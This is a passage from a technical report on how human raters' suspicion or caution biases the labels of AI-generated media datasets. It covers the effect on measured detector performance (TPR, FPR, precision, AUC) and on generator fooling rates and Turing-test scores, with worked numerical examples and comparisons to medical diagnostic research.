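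Annotators for this dataset were also told to count memes, cartoons and ordinary photo edits as "fake", so the label does not show that AI was involved.

The experts who labelled the real-world cases in the Microsoft–Northwestern–WITNESS benchmark worked for a WITNESS service that analyses suspected deepfakes for journalists and fact-checkers. They labelled a case "likely-manipulated" if they found evidence of AI manipulation and "likely-authentic" if they did not. This rule leans towards "real", because a fake that left no evidence would be labelled "likely-authentic". The people who submitted the cases presumably leaned the other way. Cases that the experts could not resolve, often because of poor quality or heavy compression, stayed in the dataset with the label "inconsistent".

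### When fact-checkers supply the verdict

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's record of online misinformation, which covers 135,838 fact checks. The project's 83 raters had to treat each fact check as the truth rather than judge for themselves whether an image was AI-generated. If an image looked AI-generated but the fact check did not mention AI, raters did not record it as AI. Dufour and colleagues noticed several such images.

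This rule stops raters' suspicion from changing the record, but fact-checkers' suspicion still can. In the data, AI images are rare until early 2023, then rise quickly until they are almost as common as ordinary photo manipulations. To see how much of this rise was due to attention, Dufour and colleagues calculated a "Hype Index", the average number of fact checks per image. The index for AI images rose sharply in early 2023, around the time a generated picture of the Pope in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back.

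Dufour and colleagues conclude that the rise in AI images probably reflects both real growth and a change in what fact-checkers chose to cover. They counted each image once, so repeated fact checks of the Pope's jacket did not inflate the trend. Fact-checkers may also have become more willing to label a doubtful image as AI-generated. The Hype Index cannot show this because it measures how often fact-checkers wrote about an image, not how much evidence they required.

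Labels for media found online can depend much less on anyone's impression. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images by following news events and fact checks. Reviewers included an image only if they had evidence about that specific image, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph behind an edit, or a published investigation. For the 638 real photographs, they relied on photographers' credits, editorial records and archives.

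An investigation may rest partly on an expert's judgement, so this method doesn't exclude human criteria altogether. It also favours fakes that somebody has exposed, because a forgery that no one questioned would leave no evidence for the reviewers to find.

### Which items get dropped

Dataset makers often discard items they cannot classify, and a criterion shift can change which items they discard. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, labellers marked an image "unknown" if they found neither clear traits nor a source, and the published totals include only real and fake items. If labellers became more suspicious, many of their new "fake" labels might go to images they would previously have called "unknown". The dataset would then grow by adding the items with the weakest evidence.

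Lin and colleagues used 232 of the 939 images then in the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, after leaving out those whose authenticity they found too hard to determine.

For MIRAGE, Xia and colleagues kept only the images on which three annotators and the platform's flag agreed, which left 11,559 of 15,000. A criterion shift changes the balance of AI and real images that pass such a filter. Suppose the platform's flags are all correct, half the images are AI, and the annotators make independent mistakes. Three cautious raters would all be right about 22% of the AI images and 51% of the real ones, so AI images would make up 30% of the filtered set. Three suspicious raters would reverse these figures, and AI images would make up 70%. If the three annotators always made the same mistakes, AI images would make up 43% of the set with cautious raters and 57% with suspicious ones.

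All the labels in this example are correct. A wrong label could pass the filter only if the platform and all three annotators made the same mistake. But the filter also removes images that people find confusing. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that human annotation captures only identifiable forgeries, so they added images from 64 generation pipelines to cover more convincing ones.

### Fakes that fooled people

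Yan and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction for their Chameleon benchmark. They collected more than 150,000 AI images from three art websites, removed small, duplicate and inappropriate ones, and then asked 20 workers whether each remaining image could have been taken with a camera. They kept only images that two workers had both taken for real, and the final set has 11,170 of them. The real images, mostly from the photography site Unsplash, only had to fit one of four subject categories.

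The workers' criterion therefore determined how hard the benchmark is. If each image looks equally artificial to every worker, two workers with the same criterion will always agree. Two cautious workers would then keep the 40% of AI images that look least artificial, and two suspicious workers would keep only the least artificial 20%.

A detector that relies on the same visible signs, and flags anything more AI-like than the average real photograph, would catch 66% of the AI images that the cautious workers kept but only 32% of those that the suspicious workers kept. Its false-positive rate would be 50% in both cases, because the workers' verdicts do not affect the real images. If someone rebuilt Chameleon in the same way with more suspicious workers, detectors could appear to have got worse even though they had not changed and every label was right.

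A detector that uses traces invisible to people might be unaffected. When Chameleon appeared in 2024, Yan and colleagues tested nine detectors on it, and almost all of them classified its AI images as real. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026) presents a commercial detector that correctly identifies 95.4% of the AI images and 98.9% of the real ones. Images that fool people are evidently no longer hard for the best detectors.

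Chameleon also has a flaw unrelated to anyone's criterion. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that all 14,863 real images in the released set are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the AI images is. A program could separate the two classes almost perfectly by width alone, although this barely helps detectors that resize images first.

Selecting items that fool a judge can also select mislabelled items, because a judge who answers correctly appears to be fooled when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could check the original labels. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 tested classifiers got "wrong".

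Guo writes the share of wrong labels after such a filter as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels before the filter, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that pass, and f is the share of all items that pass. Suppose 1% of the images from the art websites had really been photographs. Workers who called them real would have been right, but the filter would have kept them as AI images that fool people. Two cautious workers would pass 80% of these photographs and about 40% of all the images, which doubles the share of wrong labels to 2%. With two suspicious workers, 60% of the photographs and about 20% of all the images would pass, and the share would be 3%.

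The 1% is invented, and Chameleon's true figure may be much lower. The websites supplied the prompts behind the AI images, and Yan and colleagues used them to discard images that did not match. A photograph on an art site would not normally come with a prompt.

### Checks against the truth

Finding out whether raters' criteria have biased a dataset's labels would require comparing the labels with provenance for a sample of items. No one seems to have done this for a large dataset of AI media found online. The filter for MIRAGE made a similar comparison, between annotators' verdicts and the platforms' flags, but Xia and colleagues treated the flags as preliminary and used disagreements only to discard images. If the flags were reliable, counting how many images flagged as AI and how many flagged as real the annotators rejected would show whether they leaned towards calling images AI or real.

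A second round of human labelling is a poor substitute for provenance. Two projects relabelled ImageNet, and they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. The first found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong, and the second found 15.7%. The projects used different methods, so the measured error rate depends partly on who checks the labels and how. For AI media, a more suspicious second team would change many labels from real to fake, even if the original labels were correct.

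A few projects test their annotators against known answers as they go. In *Defake-o3* (2026), annotators judged whether descriptions of supposed flaws in AI images were valid. The researchers mixed in control items from real images, including flaws they had a model invent. If annotators accepted more than 5% of the control items in a batch of about 1,000, the whole batch had to be done again. This limits something very like the false-alarm rate F, but it does not measure the hit rate H, so annotators who rejected nearly everything would pass.

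Nobody appears to have shown a criterion bias in any of the datasets in the table, but few of their makers have ruled one out.

| Dataset | Can suspicion change which items get in? | Can it change the labels? | Criterion bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeak | No | No | Ruled out by design |
| Microsoft–Northwestern–WITNESS, generated part | No | No | Ruled out by design |
| Microsoft–Northwestern–WITNESS, real-world cases | Yes, through submissions | Yes | Possible |
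| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Yes, through submissions and "unknown" items | Yes | Possible |
| Political deepfakes test set (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, through accusations and exclusions | Yes, mainly for items that nearly everyone calls fake | Possible |
| AMMeBa | Yes, through fact-checkers' choices | Yes, through fact-checkers' verdicts | Possible |
| WildAIGC-Bench | Yes, through what others expose | Only where an investigation relied on judgement | Possible, but limited |
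| MIRAGE, human-curated part | Yes, through disagreements | Only if the platform's flag is also wrong | Possible, mainly in the class balance |
| Chameleon | Yes, for AI images | No | Possible in its difficulty, ruled out in its labels |

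## What shifted labels do to a detector's measured performance

Developers score a detector by comparing its verdicts with the labels in a test set. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are AI. If the rater who assigned the labels is sometimes wrong, the measured values of all three can be far from the true ones.

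Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect reference standard, such as doctors' diagnoses or an older test. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) uses the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" for the results, because they measure only how often the test and the reference agree.

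### When the errors are independent

Suppose a share p of the items is AI-generated, the rater has hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, and the detector and the rater make errors independently within each class. The detector is then equally likely to flag an AI-generated item whether or not the rater recognised it, and equally likely to flag a real item whether or not the rater mistook it for AI.

The items labelled "AI" are a mixture. AI items that the rater recognised make up a share pH of the whole set, and the detector flags them at its true-positive rate. Real items that the rater mistook for AI make up (1 − p)F, and the detector flags them at its false-positive rate. So

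measured TPR = [pH·TPR + (1 − p)F·FPR] / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The items labelled "real" are the AI items that the rater missed and the real ones that the rater recognised:

measured FPR = [p(1 − H)·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − F)·FPR] / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

Precision divides the flagged items that carry the label "AI" by all flagged items:

measured precision = [pH·TPR + (1 − p)F·FPR] / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR]

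For example, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 180 of 200 AI items and 40 of 800 real ones. The cautious rater labels 120 of the AI items and 160 of the real ones "AI". The detector flags 90% of those 120 and 5% of those 160, so its measured TPR is 116 of 280, or 41%. The table gives the other results, which are all calculated.

| | Correct labels | Cautious rater's labels | Suspicious rater's labels |
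|---|---|---|---|
| Items labelled "AI" | 200 | 280 | 480 |
| AI items among them | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| TPR | 90% | 41% | 33% |
| FPR | 5% | 14% | 12% |
| Precision | 82% | 53% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 73% | 62% |

Suppose the cautious rater labelled the test set in January and again in June, by which time they had become the suspicious rater. The detector's TPR and FPR would both fall and its precision would rise, as if someone had raised its threshold. A developer might conclude that the detector had become stricter, when the rater had started calling items AI-generated on weaker evidence.

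### Why the measures move in different directions

The suspicious rater labels 200 more items "AI" than the cautious rater does, and 160 of those are real. The detector correctly leaves most of these unflagged, but the developer counts each unflagged item as a miss, so the measured TPR falls. The other 40 are AI-generated items that the cautious rater had labelled "real". The detector flags 36 of them, which no longer count as false positives, so the measured FPR falls too.

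The detector flags the same 220 items whoever does the labelling, so its measured precision depends only on how many of them have the label "AI". If q is the true precision, the measured value is

qH + (1 − q)F

A lower criterion raises both H and F, so it always raises the measured precision. A rater who called everything "AI" would give any detector a precision of 100%.

Most of the loss in TPR comes from the raters' weak discrimination, not from their criterion. A rater with the same d′ of 1.10 and a neutral criterion would give the detector a TPR of 37%, an FPR of 13% and a precision of 63%. This is already a 53-percentage-point drop in TPR, and moving the criterion to either of the two raters' positions changes TPR by only about 4 more points. The criterion has a much larger effect on precision. The weak d′ lowers precision by 19 points, and from there one rater's criterion lowers it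 by about 10 more, while the other's raises it by about 10.

The criterion would still affect the measured TPR if the raters were better. With a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion, the measured TPR would be 71%. The same two criteria, +0.29 and −0.29, would give 78% and 63%, a gap of 15 points compared with 8 for the weaker raters. When most items are real, even a good rater's false alarms make up a noticeable share of the "AI" labels, and a small criterion shift changes that share a lot.

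Wrong labels also make a detector's measured TPR and FPR depend on the base rate. With correct labels, the two rates don't depend on the share of AI items, which is one reason researchers like them. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that this advantage disappears when the reference labels are imperfect. If half the items in the example were AI, the cautious rater's labels would give the same detector a TPR of 69% and an FPR of 33%, instead of 41% and 14%. Two test sets with equally good raters could therefore produce very different scores for the same detector.

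If a rater never calls a real item "AI" (F = 0), all the items labelled "AI" are AI, so the measured TPR is correct as long as the errors are independent. Labellers who say "AI" only when they have proof come close to this. The measured FPR is still too high, because the fakes they couldn't prove are labelled "real".

### Rankings and threshold-free scores

People who only want to know which of two detectors is better can tolerate some distortion if it affects both equally. When the errors are independent, only some scores keep detectors in the right order.

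Let a be the share of AI items among those labelled "AI", and b the share among those labelled "real". The formulas above then simplify to

measured TPR − measured FPR = (a − b)(TPR − FPR)

For the cautious rater, a is 0.43 and b is 0.11, so the difference between the two rates shrinks to about a third of its true value. For the suspicious rater, it shrinks to about a quarter. For a given rater, the difference shrinks by the same factor for every detector, so the detectors' ranking by this difference doesn't change, but the gaps between them become harder to distinguish from chance.

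The area under the ROC curve, which needs no threshold, behaves similarly. It rests on comparing pairs of one AI item and one real item. With wrong labels, some of the pairs contain two items of the same class, which makes the comparison a coin toss, and in some pairs the classes are reversed. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) derives a formula for the result that amounts to

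measured area = (a − b) × true area + (1 − a + b) / 2

If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 5% corresponds to a true area under the ROC curve of 98%. The measured area would be 65% with the cautious rater's labels and 62% with the suspicious rater's. A perfect detector would get only 66% and 63%. The perfect detector still scores higher, but both detectors would look poor.

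F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, is another popular score. It can rank detectors in the wrong order even when all errors are independent. The detector in the example has a true F1 of 86%. A second detector, which catches every AI item but also flags 10% of the real ones, has a true F1 of 83%. With the suspicious rater's labels, their scores become 46% and 51%, and with the cautious rater's, 46% and 49%. Both raters label too many items "AI", which favours the detector that flags more.

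If a detector's errors are independent of the rater's, its measured accuracy also can't exceed the accuracy of the labels, as long as the rater is right more than half the time on each class. On the set with 20% AI items, the suspicious rater's labels are 64% right and the cautious rater's are 76% right. A detector that scored 80% against either rater's labels would have to share that rater's mistakes more often than chance would produce.

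### A detector that copies the rater

Suppose a second detector labels every item exactly as the suspicious rater does. It catches 80% of the AI items and wrongly flags 40% of the real ones. Measured against that rater's labels, it has a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 0% and a precision of 100%, but its true precision is 33%.

| Accuracy on the same 1,000 items | Better detector | Copy of the suspicious rater |
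|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 94% | 64% |
| Suspicious rater's labels | 62% | 100% |
| Cautious rater's labels, same impressions of each item | 73% | 80% |
| Cautious rater's labels, unrelated impressions | 73% | 56% |

The third row is the most worrying because it shows that hiring another rater may not expose the copy. If both raters find the same pictures suspicious and differ only in their cut-off, the copy still beats the better detector on the cautious rater's labels. It loses only if the new rater makes mistakes on different items.

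Real detectors would copy people only partly. If a detector follows the suspicious rater's verdict on a random 10% of items and works like the better detector on the rest, its true accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, to 91%, but its measured accuracy rises by almost 4 points, to 66%. A developer who kept whichever version had the higher measured accuracy would gradually move towards a detector that fully copies the rater.

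Training on human labels can have this effect without anyone intending it. If the suspicious rater labelled a training set with 20% AI items, two thirds of the examples labelled "AI" would be real. Hidden traces of a generator would predict these labels only moderately well, since the rater missed some items with such traces and labelled many without them "AI". Waxy skin or studio lighting might predict the labels better, because the rater went by such cues. Training reinforces whatever predicts the label, so the detector learns to flag polished photographs, and doing so also raises its score on a test set labelled by similar raters.

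Shared errors can improve some measured scores and leave others poor. Suppose the better detector's 40 false positives are all photographs that the suspicious rater also called "AI", and its 20 misses are all fakes that the rater also missed. Its measured precision is then 91%, above the true 82%, and its measured FPR is 4%, below the true 5%. Its measured TPR is still only 42%, because the rater's other false alarms count as fakes that the detector missed.

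### What medical researchers have found

Foody's simulations with several popular scores show that the scores are usually too low when the errors of the classifier and the reference are independent, and can be too high when the errors are strongly correlated. In an extreme case, a classifier no better than a coin toss can obtain a fairly high score if 30% of the reference labels are wrong and the classifier shares these mistakes. For example, suppose the classifier is right about 50 of 100 items and the reference is wrong about 30 of the other 50. If the classifier makes the same mistakes on those 30, it agrees with the reference on 80 items, so its measured accuracy is 80%.

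Even a moderate correlation between two tests' errors can have a large effect on measured performance. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of infections, while the reference test detects 50% and has no false positives. If the tests miss infections independently, 40% of infected patients test positive on both. That is 80% of those the reference test finds, so the new test's measured detection rate is correct. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, 48% test positive on both, and the new test appears to detect 96% of infections.

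In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually had a limited effect on the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not, which is the case for the better detector and the copy.

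The formulas above are easy to apply in the wrong direction. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) compare methods for recovering a test's true performance. One method, which they attribute to Brenner, has the same form as the formulas for turning true rates into measured ones. Applying it to already distorted rates distorts them again. In one clinical dataset, it changed a sensitivity of 65% to 50%, while another method gave 89%. All the methods they tested did badly when the errors were correlated.

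Whether a reference is adequate also depends on what the model is supposed to detect. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, discusses models that researchers test against experts' readings of the same X-ray. Those readings are an adequate reference for finding a dark area on the image, but not for finding the disease. Likewise, raters who look at a photograph can provide a good reference for whether it looks AI-generated. A detector that agrees with them has learned to predict how the photograph looks to raters, which may be useful but is a different task from detecting whether AI generated it.

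### Do detectors make the same mistakes as people?

How much this matters for AI media depends on how many errors detectors share with raters, and early evidence suggested they share very few. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared 60 people with two algorithms on the same videos. People mistook good deepfakes for real videos 75.5% of the time, while some versions of the algorithms could identify videos of this kind. The algorithms also missed many deepfakes that looked obviously fake to people.

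There is a technical reason to expect such differences. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, argue that an image detector should rely on faint traces, invisible to people, that cameras and generators leave in a file. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that the parts of pictures that influenced detectors were a poor match for the parts that people pointed to as signs of AI.

Detectors that use hidden traces also make errors. Ricker and colleagues trained one on compressed real photographs and uncompressed AI images, and it learned to treat compression as a sign that a picture was real. Compressing new pictures lowered its AI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of about 0.5 for both real and AI images. Raters would not notice light compression, so these errors might be nearly independent of the raters' errors. Heavy compression also blurs the picture for people, so the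 detector and the raters may then fail on the same items.

Newer detectors based on multimodal models, which process both images and text, may be closer to people. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compared 136 people with four such models on photographs like those used as evidence in consumer disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts, and on AI versions of them. The people had an H of 65% and an F of 36%. The models never called a real photograph AI, but they caught only 44% of the AI images on average.

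Image by image, people's accuracy correlated with the models' at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' accuracy correlated with each other's at 0.66 to 0.84. The models made no mistakes on real photographs, so they shared none of the people's false alarms, and the overlap with people probably comes from the AI images. Both groups caught more than 90% of the images from the generator Qwen-Image-Plus. Both did worst on those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, of which people caught 48.5% and the models 5.9%. It is therefore reasonable to assume that these models' verdicts are independent of people's on real photographs, but not on AI images.

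If people like Tan and colleagues' participants labelled a set with equal numbers of real and AI photographs, a model with no false positives would still appear to have some. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the four models, caught 58% of the AI images. If its errors were independent of people's, its measured false positive rate would be about 20%, all from AI images that it caught but people labelled "real". The rate would be somewhat lower in practice, because the model and people tend to miss the same images. Labels for receipts would be especially unreliable, because people called 51% of the real ones synthetic.

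Some fakes are hard for every kind of detector. Yu and colleagues tested three families of models on 600 AI images: detectors that work only on the image, multimodal models specialised in forensics, and general-purpose ones. They found 96 images that at least three quarters of the models in every family missed. If the families had failed independently, there would have been about 42 such images. The comparison did not include people, so it doesn't show whether human raters would miss the same 96.

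Some cues in AI-written text are obvious to both people and software. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a benchmark for AI-text detectors, and found that about 95% of the texts generated with one Claude model opened with a phrase such as "Here is". A detector trained on these texts relied heavily on such words, and adding a similar opening to human writing could make the detector misclassify it as AI-generated. A rater who saw the same opening would probably make the same mistake. If that rater had supplied the labels, the developer would count the detector's error as a correct answer.

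The area under the ROC curve does not protect against shared errors. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) examines labels whose error rate varies from item to item, and proves that under certain conditions the detector with the largest true area also has the largest measured area. One condition is that an item more likely to be AI must also be more likely to get the label "AI". The photograph of American troops that fooled most players of the Microsoft quiz breaks this condition, because people called it AI more often than they did many AI images. A detector that scored items by the suspicious rater's impressions would have a true area of 78% and a measured area of 100%.

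### Measured effects of wrong labels

McHugh and colleagues simulated a medical test on 100 healthy and 100 sick patients. When they changed 5% of the diagnoses at random, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.977 to 0.940. They calculated that even a perfect test would almost certainly fail to reach 99% sensitivity or specificity if 5% of the diagnoses were wrong. So if a detector scores 99% on human-labelled media, either the labels are nearly perfect or the detector makes the same errors as the raters.

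McHugh and colleagues then analysed a real trial of a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three experts had diagnosed 447 patients from their records. The test's area under the curve was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom the experts and the treating doctors all agreed, 0.852 for the 410 with a majority diagnosis, and 0.818 for all 447, when every patient had to be given a diagnosis. Adding random errors to the diagnoses of the 290, at the rates estimated for the two larger groups, produced similar values of 0.839 and 0.815.

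This shows that wrong diagnoses could explain the whole decline, but not that they did. Patients whose diagnoses experts disagree about may also be harder for the blood test to classify, which would lower its true performance as well. The same uncertainty applies when detectors do worse on AI media that raters disagree about.

The best-known study of wrong test labels in machine learning is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). They used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had five online workers check each flagged label. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Correcting the errors in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, hardly changed the ranking of 34 models.

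Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on only the mislabelled images, and the ranking nearly reversed when they replaced the original labels with corrected ones. The large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, while the small model ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes, much as a detector might learn a rater's.

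The method probably exaggerates this reversal. The software used predictions from the model ResNet-50 to help find suspicious labels and to propose alternatives, and a correction counted only if most workers chose the proposed alternative. This gave ResNet-50 and the closely related ResNet-18 an advantage on these images. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

Researchers have rarely measured label errors for AI media, and none appear to have scored detectors again after replacing human labels with provenance. The effect of criterion shifts on published rankings is therefore unknown. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a second review of about a tenth of its items. The second reviewer disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels. Most of these disagreements involved the label "unknown". Only 2.1% of the videos,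 0.6% of the audio clips and none of the images changed between "real" and "fake".

Random mistakes therefore seem to be rare in this dataset, and rare mistakes have a limited effect on measured performance. If 1% of the labels in each class were wrong in the worked example, the detector's measured TPR would be 87% instead of 90%, and its precision would be 81% instead of 82%. But Chandra and colleagues' check can't reveal a mistake that both reviewers make, and McHugh and colleagues describe the same risk of shared mistakes in panels of doctors.

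DetectRL had a much larger labelling error, apparently unrelated to anyone's judgement. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that 336 of the 1,008 records labelled as human in one of DetectRL's prepared sets contained machine text. (Their main text describes the error the other way round, as human text labelled as machine.) With a third of the "human" records mislabelled, a perfect detector would have a measured FPR of 33%. So would the detector from the worked example, although its true FPR is 5%.

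## What shifted judgements do to the scores of generative models

When people judge the output of a generative model, their verdicts are the measurement. A common score is the fooling rate, the share of a generator's items that people take for real:

fooling rate = 1 − H

The cautious rater gives a generator 40% and the suspicious rater gives it 20%, although both tell AI items from real ones equally well.

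If the cautious rater lowers the cut-off by 0.59 units, becoming the suspicious rater, the generator's score falls exactly as much as if its items had come to look 0.59 units more artificial. Only ratings of real items can distinguish the two cases. F rises from 20% to 40% if the cut-off has moved, but stays at 20% if the generator has got worse.

A criterion shift can also hide progress. Suppose a company tests its generator with the cautious rater in January, then tests a better generator, with a d′ of only 0.51, with the suspicious rater in June. Both generators score 40%, though the cautious rater would have given the new one 63%. If the company had mixed items from both generators in one session, the same cut-off would have applied to both, and either rater would have ranked them correctly.

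Individual viewers can give the same generators very different scores. According to Kellogg Insight, some people in the Northwestern quiz recognised only 32% of the AI images and others recognised all of them, so their fooling rates ranged from 0 to 68%. Ability and the choice of images must explain some of that range, but we can't tell how much from the fooling rate.

For some purposes, a score should reflect the raters' criterion. A platform that wants to know how many of its users will believe a fake needs the fooling rate at those users' actual criterion. Because that rate depends on the users' criterion as well as the generator, it is a mistake to read it as a property of the generator.

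### Single items and pairs

If a test shows only AI items, or reports only the answers to them, its score shifts with the raters' criterion and can't be corrected for it. If a test also shows real items and reports F, readers can calculate d′ and estimate the fooling rate under a neutral criterion. A third design shows one real and one AI item side by side and asks which is AI. Raters then need no cut-off, because they can choose the item that looks more artificial.

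| Score for the generator | Cautious rater | Suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate on single AI items | 40% | 20% |
| Errors on equal numbers of AI and real items | 30% | 30% |
| Fooling rate recalculated for a neutral criterion | 29% | 29% |
| Pairs in which the rater takes the AI item for the real one | 22% | 22% |

When a rater picks one item from each pair, the share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve, which is 78% for both raters. With equal bell curves, it is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. The same ability therefore produces a higher percentage in pairs than on single items. *Most Americans Aren't Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows*, by Đuđić Kalinin, describes a study by the marketer Joe Youngblood in which 4,016 US consumers tried to pick the AI image out of two and were right 71.63% of the time. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.81.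 A neutral rater with that d′ would get only 66% of single images right.

Raters may still prefer one side. If the cautious rater favoured the left-hand item by half a unit of evidence, they would be right about 87% of the time when the AI item was on the left and 66% when it was on the right. The average, 77%, is almost what it would be without the preference, so putting the AI item on each side equally often removes nearly all of the preference's effect on the score.

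### HYPE, an early benchmark

*HYPE* appeared in 2019, when the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *HYPE* took several precautions that would keep raters close to neutral. It told them that half the pictures were fake, because workers on the recruitment platform could otherwise have learned the ratio from online forums and started with different expectations. It paid two cents for each correct answer, whether the picture was real or fake. It admitted only people who had correctly classified at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes in a qualifying test. The cautious rater would have failed on the fakes, and the suspicious rater on the real images.

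Thirty raters judged each generator. The table gives the results for small pictures of celebrities' faces, with d′ and c calculated from the published error rates.

| Generator | Fooling rate | False-alarm rate F | HYPE score (all errors) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 62% | 39% | 51% | −0.04 | +0.29 |
| ProGAN | 46% | 34% | 40% | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| BEGAN | 6% | 14% | 10% | 2.63 | −0.22 |
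| WGAN-GP | 2% | 6% | 4% | 3.68 | −0.28 |

Raters judged 62% of StyleGAN's faces and only 61% of the photographs to be real, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The 62% fooling rate alone could suggest that the faces looked more real than photographs. The HYPE score of 51% is less misleading because it counts both fakes judged real and photographs judged fake as errors.

Despite the precautions, c rose steadily as the generators improved. Raters lowered their cut-off for the better generators, from 1.56 for WGAN-GP to 0.27 for StyleGAN, but a neutral cut-off would have fallen further, from 1.84 to about 0. The fooling rates therefore exaggerate the differences between the generators. They ranged from 2% to 62%, but would have ranged from 3% to 51% with a neutral criterion.

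Counting all errors doesn't completely remove the criterion's effect. At the invented raters' d′ of 1.10, a neutral rater gets 29% of answers wrong and one with a c of +1 or −1 gets 37% wrong, so a strong lean in either direction makes the generator look better. The same is true of HYPE's other version, which flashed pictures for between a tenth of a second and a second and measured how long people needed to see them to reach about 75% accuracy, because a rater with a strong lean would need longer. But that version told raters after each answer whether they were right, which should have discouraged a lean, since half the pictures were fake.

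A generator's score also depends on the real images it is compared with. StyleGAN scored 51% against photographs 64 pixels wide and 28% against photographs 1,024 pixels wide. HYPE notes that some sets of real images already look less realistic because of their low resolution.

### One partner or two in a Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. In many recent, simpler versions, the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether that partner is human, so the machine's score is its fooling rate, or how often it is judged human.

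*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test of this kind. With the most successful instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. In a controlled experiment reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. In both tests, interrogators mistook about a third of the real people for machines.

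When interrogators judge one partner at a time, GPT-4's 54% should be compared with the 67% for real people, not with the 50% expected from guessing. The two rates give a d′ of 0.34 and a c of +0.27, so interrogators had a slight ability to tell GPT-4 from real people and leaned towards answering "human". With the same ability and an equally strong lean the other way, they would have judged GPT-4 human only 33% of the time and real people 46%, and the same model would have seemed to fail clearly.

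Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's design partly for this reason. They note that an interrogator with a single partner could err by judging everyone human or everyone a machine, whereas using two partners fixes the base rate at one human and one machine. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes with both partners on a split screen.

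When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators chose it as the human over the real person in 73% of its games. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, in 56% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. Across all the games, interrogators took the real person for the machine 47% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the one-third from the earlier tests, because interrogators had to label one participant as the machine in every game, and the real person's opponents ranged from ELIZA to GPT-4.5.

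General suspicion can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because an interrogator who thought everyone online was a machine would still have had to choose one of the two partners as the human. A preference for one side of the screen would move the win rate towards 50% if the machine appeared equally often on each side. The 73% win rate corresponds to a d′ of about −0.86, which means that the people showed more of what interrogators took for signs of a machine than GPT-4.5 did.

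The paired design does not correct judges' mistaken ideas about how humans write. Without instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, so its score depended heavily on whether it matched those ideas. The human opponents also affect the score. LLaMa-3.1 with the character won 65% of its games among online workers and 45% among students. The students may have been better judges or more recognisably human, and the instructions also differed slightly between the two groups.

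*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* describes an experiment with undisclosed AI teammates, in which the fooling rate depends on how "not sure" answers are counted. The rate is 52% if only "human" answers count as fooled, 62% if unsure answers are left out, and 68% if every answer except "AI" counts. For human teammates, the figures are 56%, 67% and 72%. The AI scores slightly lower than people under all three methods, but a report that gave only one of the AI's scores could make it look either average or very convincing.

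### Do newer image generators fool more people?

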